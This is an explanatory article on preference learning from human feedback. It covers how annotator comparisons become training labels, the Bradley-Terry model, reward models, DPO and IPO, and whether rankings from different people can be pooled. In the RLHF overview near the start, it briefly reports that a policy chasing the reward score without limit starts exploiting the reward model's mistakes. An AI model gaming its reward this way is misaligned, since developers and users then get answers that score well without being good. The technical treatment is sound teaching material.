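# Preference learning from human feedback and the comparability of rankings across people

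## What is a preference label, and why do developers ask for comparisons?

Preference learning from human feedback is a family of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements of which output is better. In the most common form, a person reads two answers a language model has given to the same request and picks one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, usually from many people, and turn them into numbers that guide further training. This requires an assumption about what different people's choices have in common, which matters most when people want different things from a model.

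Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained model. Predicting text is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 instead produced three more writing assignments.

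The text a user types is the prompt, and the text the model returns is the answer. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one. Researchers call a model described this way a policy. An annotator is a person, often a paid contractor, who judges answers for training or evaluation. A preference label is a record that an annotator chose one answer over another for a given prompt.

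Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these labels to use. Ouyang and colleagues followed three steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them.
2. Annotators compare answers that the model itself has produced. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices; it gives every answer a single number.
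3. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the policy near the model from step 1, because a policy that pursues the score without limit starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Annotators take no part in the third step, which OpenAI ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Their judgements of answer quality could therefore affect the policy at that stage only through the reward model's score. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, does not use a separate reward model but learns from the same kind of label.

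### From the annotation screen to the dataset

This project produced the InstructGPT models, and its published screenshots show how an annotator labels answers. She sees a prompt and several answers. She rates each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticks yes-or-no boxes for questions such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgement. On a second page, she ranks all the answers from best to worst. The interface encourages ties where two answers seem about equally good.

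The ranking then becomes a set of pairs. Four answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. OpenAI dropped the tied pairs. Each remaining pair becomes a record of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

That record omits most of what the annotator did on the screen. The formula that trains the reward model does not use her ratings from 1 to 7 or her ticks, which hold some of her reasons. An annotator who slightly preferred one answer leaves the same record as one who found the other answer useless. OpenAI did keep track of who labelled each comparison, since the team later sorted the comparisons by annotator for a test, but the training formula has no term for the annotator or for how she understood the instructions that day. Because of the cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one annotator.

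Other projects gave annotators different options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), annotators could choose either option, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded the "cannot compare" responses. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. It ran from "A much better" to "B much better" with no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference still had to pick a side. Graded scales like this collect some information about the strength of a preference, but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and keeps ratings only as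 side information.

When several annotators do judge the same pair, developers may discard even more information. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent projects replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before fitting a model. A six-to-four vote then produces the same label as a ten-to-nil vote.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

A preference label records only ordinal information, meaning which option a person prefers. Cardinal information also includes how much more they prefer it. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read three answers to a question about removing a wine stain, and each could honestly report how satisfied they would be with each answer, from 0 to 10.

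| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Ben | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Ana and Ben both rank A above B and B above C. Splitting each ranking into pairs gives the same three labels, so nobody could tell the two people apart from the data. Yet they would want different things from a model. Suppose each can choose between answer B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss is worth 5 on average to both, but B is worth 8 to Ana and only 2 to Ben, so Ana does better with B and Ben does better with the coin toss. Real users face similar draws, because a policy is a probability distribution over answers and each prompt draws an answer from it.

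Treating Ana's 9 in the table as equal to Ben's 9 is an interpersonal comparison, which neither the ranking nor each person's own scale supports.

### The case for comparisons over scores

Comparisons lose a lot of information, but developers use them because scores depend on each annotator's own scale. One annotator's 5 may be another's 7, and the same annotator may mark more harshly after a run of good answers. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a generous marker and a severe one can still agree on which of two answers is better.

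Long before language models existed, the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) how to infer the distance between items on a scale from choices alone. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times will not always pick the same one, so the impression each sample makes must vary from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defined a scale on which these impressions follow a normal distribution. The closer two samples are on this scale, the more often a person's choice between them changes, so Thurstone could estimate the distance between them from the proportion of times the person picks one over the other.

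In the simplest version of the law, the impression each sample makes varies independently and by the same amount, and the standard deviation of that variation is the unit of distance. If a person picks the first sample half of the time, the two samples are at the same point on the scale. If she picks it 76% of the time, they are about one unit apart, and at 92%, about two units. The law thus turns ordinal choices into a scale with distances, as a reward model does with a slightly different curve. But the unit is based on the person's own inconsistency, so a large distance means that she can reliably tell which sample she prefers, even if the difference matters little to her.

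The law in this form concerns one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone extended it, more cautiously, to a group in which each member judges each pair once. He thought this step was probably safe for lifted weights. He was less certain about handwriting or English composition, where he called the assumption safe at least "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the sample. Decades later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that he had grown bored with weights and had begun to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He now wrote that the group assumption is almost certainly false for some questions of this sort. For example, nobody should expect a population's liking for artichokes or oysters to follow a bell curve. He proposed to assume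 a normal distribution only for each person's own repeated judgements, and to measure how tastes are spread across the group. The InstructGPT data could not support that procedure, because it needs the same person to judge the same things repeatedly.

Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning for a practical reason: they wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without writing down a formula for success. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or program one, which is a reason to ask them for judgements rather than demonstrations, but those judgements could just as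 well be scores as comparisons.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. The paper reports this as experience, without figures. In a related experiment, a program with access to the true reward stood in for the human and supplied either comparisons or exact scores. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in size that a network had difficulty predicting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The experiment shows that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from. It doesn't test human consistency, since no humans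 supplied the labels, or whether comparisons by different people belong on one scale.

### InstructGPT: who chose, and how often they agreed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and OpenAI's researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used their judgement to make the final selection, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on the flags, 75% agreement on the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Candidates who disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good answer were less likely to be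 hired, so the selection excluded some disagreement before data collection began.

The instructions changed during the project, and the researchers settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. When labelling the training data, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator who followed the instructions could therefore choose one answer in the first phase and the other in the second without changing her opinion.

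The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task.

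Two people who choose at random between two answers will agree half of the time, so 73% agreement is roughly midway between chance and unanimity. It can result from either mistakes or differences in taste. If every pair has a better answer that all annotators would recognise when judging carefully, but each annotator mistakenly picks the other about 16% of the time, agreement will be about 73%. Agreement will also be about 73% if annotators make no mistakes, all agree on 45% of the pairs, and are evenly divided by taste on the other 55%.

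The team also tested whether the reward model had only learned the habits of particular people. They split the annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. The small gap is good evidence that the groups resembled each other, but it is weak evidence about people outside these groups because all the annotators had passed the same test. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey on their background, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American.

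The method made models more useful. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and the second group of annotators favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. Ouyang and colleagues said openly that they had trained on the preferences of their annotators, who were paid and followed OpenAI's instructions, and, through those instructions, on the researchers' own preferences.

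### Human comparisons in current training

When a program can check a result, such as a mathematical answer or code that has to pass a test, developers can now reward the model for being right instead of relying on human choices. Programs can also produce preference labels. In one of Lambert's examples, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to write only in lowercase and once without it, and a few lines of code then identify the answer that follows the instruction. Lambert sees a role for human preferences on questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. Annotators also have the most room to differ on these questions for reasons other than error.

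Even there, human choices may now reach the policy indirectly, through an AI judge. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) studies models that search for sources and write long reports. It trains one model to write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, for each query. A rubric earns a reward if its scores rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. It earns further rewards for its format and for its quality as rated by an AI judge. The rubrics are then used to score reports that a second model writes during training. Human comparisons no longer grade these reports directly, but they still help decide the criteria, so any disagreement among annotators carries over into the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has a similar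 design, in which a rubric writer and an AI judge both learn from pairs of answers with one marked as preferred.

Developers also use comparisons to evaluate models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two ways of searching the web on 196 easy factual questions and reports 110 wins for one, 43 for the other and 43 ties. Arena is a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. According to Lambert, it reached annual revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

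Outsiders can't easily tell how much human comparison data the leading laboratories still train on. Lambert calls the collection and processing of this data the most opaque part of modern training. He estimates that a typical contract costs around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away, and notes that contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Very few developers of open models release human preference data together with the method they used to collect it. Lambert gives NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

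## How do reward models and direct preference optimisation turn choices into numbers?

Reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both rely on a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a score, and the gap between two options' scores determines how likely a judge is to choose one over the other. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

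### From noisy impressions to a probability

Suppose every answer y to a prompt x has a fixed score r(x,y). An annotator who reads answer a forms an impression equal to r(x,a) plus some random noise. Her impression of answer b is r(x,b) plus fresh noise, and she picks the answer that made the stronger impression. Economists call this a random utility model, and Halpern and colleagues present standard reward modelling as one case of it.

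How often she picks a depends on how the noise varies. The Bradley-Terry model follows from Gumbel noise, which has a bell-shaped distribution with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a standard Gumbel variable falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Write Δ for the score gap r(x,a) − r(x,b). If the noise on a happens to equal t, then a wins whenever the noise on b falls below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−exp(−t−Δ)). The overall probability is the average of this over all values of t, with each value weighted by its Gumbel density, exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)). Substituting u = exp(−t) turns the average into a simple integral over u from 0 to infinity:

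P(a over b) = ∫ exp(−u · (1 + exp(−Δ))) du = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

The logistic function σ converts the score gap Δ between a and b into the probability that a is chosen over b. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The odds of a over b are exp(Δ), so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds.

Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. After rescaling, the two curves differ little except where one option nearly always wins. Suppose answer A beats B in 99% of comparisons, and B beats C in 99%. C would then beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons with Gumbel noise, and about once in 600,000 with normal noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the choice of the logistic curve to its better empirical fit and mathematical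 convenience.

Sun and colleagues also explain what the noise could represent, which earlier work on RLHF had left open. In their main reading, each annotator has a fixed personal bias towards or against each answer, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness arises when an annotator judges the pair. An 80% win rate can therefore describe one person who chooses answer a 80% of the time, or a crowd in which four people out of five always choose a and the fifth always chooses b. The problem of pooling labels across people is whether developers may treat these two situations alike.

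### What one label does to the scores

To train a reward model, developers need a measure of how badly its scores fit the labels. For a label in which an annotator preferred answer w to answer l, the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l))

The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all labels. Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount, equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice.

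| Score gap, winner minus loser | Probability given to the recorded choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training changes the scores a lot when a label contradicts them and only slightly when it confirms them. The change never quite reaches zero, so if the same answer in a pair always wins, further training keeps widening the gap between the two scores.

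When annotators disagree, their opposing effects on the score gap can cancel out. Suppose answer A beats answer B in 80 of 100 comparisons. If the model gives A a probability p of winning, each of the 80 labels for A widens the gap between A's score and B's in proportion to 1 − p, and each of the 20 labels for B narrows it in proportion to p. These effects cancel when 80(1 − p) = 20p, so p = 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the score gap is ln 4, about 1.39.

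Real datasets almost never contain 100 comparisons of the same two answers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula. One such ranking drew on 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset compares each answer only once, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N unrelated scores would require a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

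A reward model can work despite this shortage because it is a neural network that computes scores from the text instead of storing a separate one for each answer. A label about one answer therefore also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the differences between such a network's scores approach the true differences as labels accumulate, if the true scores vary smoothly with the features of the text and the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. Their error bound is loosest where one answer almost always wins, so they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

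### Predicting a comparison nobody made

If B beats a third answer, C, in 70 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap between their scores is about 0.85. If C's score is 0, then B's is 0.85 and A's is about 2.23. The gap between A and C implies that A would beat C about 90% of the time (σ(2.23) = 0.903), even though nobody has compared them. With normal noise, the prediction would be 91%.

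The prediction can fail, and an annotator could easily check it. A might beat C in only 60 of 100 comparisons, perhaps because A is much clearer than B, B is a little more accurate than C, and people who compare A directly with C notice mainly that C is funnier. The majority choices would still form a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C, but no three scores can produce win rates of 80% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C.

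Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this kind of triangle as an exact test. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Here the sum is 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41, or about 1.83. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when the sum is zero around every triangle of answers (apart from cases of zero probability). A larger network can't fit a triangle that fails the test, because it still gives each answer only one score.

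Training still produces scores when the test fails. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 73%, none of which matches the observed rate. If the dataset instead held 1,000 comparisons of A with C, at the same 60% win rate, the predictions would become 61%, 51% and 62%. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers chose to show, even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

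The Bradley-Terry model can fit preference data well even when its scores don't measure how much anyone values the answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds automatically if one process generates all the preferred answers and another, independently, generates all the rejected ones. A developer can arrange this by taking every "good" answer from one model and every "bad" answer from another. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first model is than the second to write the answer.

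### What the labels leave undetermined

The loss contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so developers can add a different constant for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 2.2 to an answer about removing a wine stain and 5.1 to a poem about autumn. The labels don't show that the poem is the better answer or that it would please its reader more. Some developers fix the constant by convention, shifting the rewards so that they average zero for each prompt.

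Comparisons between answers to different prompts could supply the missing information if annotators can make them sensibly. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. But their annotators were existing reward models with added noise, which already assign a number to every answer, whatever the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can make these comparisons, such as judging a stain remedy against a poem.

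The size of the unit is as arbitrary as the zero. Let u(a) be how much an annotator values answer a, and let η, her choice sharpness, be how reliably her choices follow differences in value. She chooses a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). At η = 0 she picks at random, and as η grows her choices approach perfect reliability. We can estimate only the product of η and the difference in value from the labels. As with Thurstone's unit, a large gap between two fitted scores may therefore reflect reliable choices rather than a strong preference.

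### From scores to a policy

In the last step of RLHF, developers train the policy on these scores. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward over answers drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same answers, and it grows as the policy departs from the starting model. The KL penalty weight, β, sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in the divergence.

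This problem has an exact solution. Consider the distribution

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(x,y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖q). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the divergence in the second is never negative and vanishes only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and then rescales. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the arbitrary zero has no effect on the policy.

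The arbitrary unit still affects the trained policy. In the example, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(1.39/β), or 4 to the power 1/β. For β = 0.1, this is about a million. If the starting model was a thousand times more likely to write B than A, the trained policy would be about a thousand times more likely to write A than B, and B, which one annotator in five preferred, would almost disappear. For β = 1, the odds would only quadruple, so a starting model that gave both answers equal probability would end up writing A rather than B four times out of five, matching the annotators' preferences.

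Annotators with the same values but twice the choice sharpness would choose A 94% of the time. The score gap would double, and at β = 0.1 the odds would change by a factor of about a trillion. More careful reading would therefore have the same effect on the policy as a stronger preference. These effects hold at the exact optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it.

### How DPO removes the reward model

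The exact solution is hard to use directly, because nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible answer. The reinforcement learning step avoids the sum by sampling answers and improving the policy gradually. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the sum isn't needed at all if the aim is to fit preference labels. Their derivation starts from the best policy for some reward r:

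1. π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
2. Taking logarithms gives ln π(y|x) = ln π₀(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − ln Z(x).
3. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
4. Subtracting the reward of answer l from that of answer w gives r(x,w) − r(x,l) = β ln(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)).
5. Inserting this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss: −ln σ(β ln(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))).

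The term β ln Z(x) cancels in step 4 because both answers belong to the same prompt. It is constant for each prompt, and the labels determine the reward only up to such a constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward that Bradley-Terry labels can identify corresponds to some policy. Developers can therefore train the policy on the labels as an ordinary classifier, with β times the logarithm of its probability ratio as the reward. In the running example, the DPO loss for A and B is lowest when the policy has multiplied the odds by 4 to the power 1/β, as before.

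In 2023 experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the DPO-trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges who compared the two models' summaries directly chose the DPO model's 58% of the time.

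DPO's loss depends on how the ratio between the two answers' probabilities changes from the starting model, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%. If training changes these to 0.8% and 0.4%, the loss falls because the preferred answer has gone from a tenth as likely as the rejected one to twice as likely. Wills and colleagues point out that both answers can lose probability in this way, and that a better ratio alone doesn't establish that the model's own answers have improved.

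Later work has also narrowed the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. The equivalence assumes that the policy can take any form, but a real network has a limited number of adjustable parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the resulting error, which can arise even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The original form of DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers from the policy as it changes. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes theoretical results under which DPO needs data that cover the answers of every policy it might reach, while reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best policy. Some developers now run DPO in rounds, each time generating new answers with the current policy and collecting labels on them.

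DPO's successors change different parts of the loss. SimPO drops the starting model and uses the average log-probability per unit of text as the reward. KTO learns from answers that annotators have marked individually as good or bad. Most of these methods still reduce each answer to one number, although Nash learning works directly with pairwise win rates.

### What IPO changes

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) separate two assumptions in ordinary RLHF in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The first is that a score for each answer can stand in for the preferences between pairs. The second is that a reward model trained on collected answers will score the policy's new answers accurately. DPO avoids the second assumption because it has no separate reward model, but it still relies on the first.

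Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices can go badly wrong when the labels look unanimous. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and only three of them see the pair, there is about a 51% chance that all three choose A. The model can match that 100% win rate only with an infinite score gap. The best policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, the weight on the penalty meant to hold the policy near its starting model. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

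Ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model usually fits the labels imperfectly, which keeps the gaps finite. DPO lacks this accidental protection. Developers can stop its training early, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted a loss whose exact optimum stays reasonable. Their general objective rewards an answer by an increasing function of its probability of winning, minus the usual KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this gives the same result as RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, which can't exceed 1. Voting theorists call this average the answer's Borda score.

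For a single label, the IPO loss is the squared difference between a log-ratio and a fixed target:

loss = (ln(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a label asks the policy to multiply the odds by exp(5), about 148, and no more. Labels in the opposite direction ask for the reverse, and the best policy lies between them. If A and B are the only two answers, the two methods change the starting odds by these factors:

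| Share of annotators who choose A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 20 |
| 95% | about 6 trillion | 90 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 |

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because of this ceiling, an IPO policy that fits the label perfectly will still favour the rejected answer if the starting model favoured it by more than the target. At β = 0.1, this happens when the rejected answer was originally more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one. The experiments in the original IPO paper use simple examples with a few options, not language models.

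IPO does not assume that choices follow a logistic curve. It still uses the probability that one answer beats another, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define as the share of people who prefer the first, however slightly.

### When a ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues also question the need for the Bradley-Terry model. If developers use a reward model only to pick the best of several answers, its scores only have to put the answers in the right order, since any transformation that preserves the order will select the same answer. The scores don't have to predict how often annotators choose each one. Developers can therefore use a simpler method. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without using the competing answer as input, and use the classifier's output as the score.

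Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The labels came from simulated annotators that made errors in 5% to 38% of cases, a range the researchers consider realistic for people. Each reward model chose the best of 500 answers, and the researchers scored its choice with an existing reward model that they treated as the truth. The classifiers generally did better and held up better as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A shorter version of the work appeared at a major machine learning conference as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

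The argument works for picking the best of several answers, but it doesn't carry over to training with a KL penalty. The best policy under that penalty depends on exp(r(x,y)/β), so the sizes of the gaps matter as well as their order. If a transformation kept A, B and C in the same order but shrank the gap between A and B from 1.39 to 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the policy would multiply the odds of A against B by about 2.7 instead of about a million. As with Ana and Ben's coin toss, a ranking alone doesn't determine how a policy should spread its probability over answers. The simulated annotators in these experiments also shared one underlying reward and differed only in their random errors, so the results don't extend to people who want different answers.

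## Why are labels from different people treated as comparable?

The Bradley-Terry loss for a label, −ln σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)), has no index for the annotator, so a developer could shuffle the annotators' names across the dataset and still train exactly the same reward model. If the loss allowed people to differ, a label from annotator i would contribute

−ln σ(ηᵢ · (uᵢ(x,w) − uᵢ(x,l)))

where uᵢ is how much annotator i values each answer and ηᵢ is her choice sharpness. Pooling replaces ηᵢ · uᵢ, which could be different for every person, with the single function r. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as an implicit assumption that all annotators share the same preference mechanism.

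The theory behind the loss fits one person more naturally than a group. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove that if an annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the ideal reward model recovers her "implicit preference distribution". If she picks one answer over another four times out of five, this distribution gives the first answer four times the probability of the second. In a demonstration with 32,768 simulated comparisons, a small network recovered a distribution with two peaks. The researchers warn that such methods could have trouble when annotators hold diverse viewpoints.

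### Three conditions that would justify pooling

Pooling loses nothing if the differences in ηᵢ · uᵢ are the same for everyone. This would be the case if annotators, apart from random error, shared one ranking of the answers, including the distances between them, and also had the same choice sharpness and judged by the same criterion. Any of these three conditions can fail while the others hold.

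Suppose every annotator ranks A above B above C, and all of them see the same mix of pairs. Given enough labels and a model free to score each answer separately, the pooled scores will keep that order, even if the annotators disagree about the distances between answers. That is enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers. But the gaps between pooled scores will be right only if people share the distances as well as the order. Ana and Ben, who rated the three answers about a wine stain, had the same ranking, but Ana valued A one point above B, while Ben valued it seven points above. If we treat their points as equal and set η = 1 for both, Ana picks A over B 73% of the time and Ben 99.9%. Their pooled win rate of 87% gives a score gap of 1.86, which matches neither Ana's gap nor Ben's.

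When annotators differ in choice sharpness, their pooled choices can fail the triangle test even if they share the same distances and each follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose two annotators both value A one unit above B and B one unit above C, but one has η = 4 and the other η = 0.5. On average, they choose A over B 80% of the time, and B over C equally often. Scores that fit these rates predict that A beats C 94% of the time, but the actual rate is 87%, because the sharp annotator was already choosing almost perfectly and the other improves only from 62% to 73%.

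Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate sharpness, usually called rationality or reliability. They point out that one value per person may still be too crude, because someone can be reliable on one type of prompt and unreliable on another. These models also use a single reward for everybody, so someone who shares the majority's taste on half the prompts and has the opposite taste on the other half would appear to choose at random, with a sharpness near zero.

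The third condition, a common criterion, can fail even when annotators have the same values and take equal care. For example, when OpenAI changed the priorities in its InstructGPT instructions, one annotator still following the old rule and another following the new one could have given opposite labels without disagreeing about anything. Survey researchers would call this a failure of measurement invariance, because the same question measures different things in different people.

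Agreement rates alone don't show which condition has failed, because careless reading, different tastes and different interpretations of the instructions can all lower them.

### Why log-odds are not a common unit of welfare

Suppose Carla values answer a one unit more than answer b, and her choice sharpness is 2. Dev values a four units more than b, and his choice sharpness is 0.5. Multiplying the value difference by the sharpness gives 2 for both, so each chooses a over b with probability σ(2), or 88%. Carla might be a careful reader with a mild preference and Dev a distracted reader with a strong one, but we couldn't tell them apart from ordinary labels on this pair, however many we collected.

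Now suppose Dev prefers b as consistently as Carla prefers a. Carla chooses a 88% of the time and Dev chooses it 12% of the time. Pooled equally, their labels give a win rate of 50% and a score gap of zero, which suggests that the choice between the answers doesn't matter. But on the scale we assumed, Dev gains four units from b and Carla loses one, so b is better by three units in total.

Log-odds would measure welfare on a common scale only if everyone's utilities were already in a common unit and everyone had the same sharpness. We assumed such a unit in the example when we said that Dev's gap is four times Carla's. Without that assumption, the labels give us no reason to say that Dev cares more than Carla, less, or the same amount.

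### A measurement, a vote, or the developer's standard

The assumptions needed to pool labels from different people depend on what we think a label is. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem, and the model offers one blunt answer and one gentle answer. Seven of ten annotators choose the gentle one.

We might read the labels as measurements of a shared quality. On this reading, one answer is better, annotators sometimes misjudge which, and the three who chose the blunt answer probably made a mistake. Halpern and colleagues say the usual approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Pooling labels then makes sense, and more labels help. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, a majority of three will pick it 93% of the time. This assumes that the same answer is better for everyone concerned and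 that annotators don't all make the same mistake.

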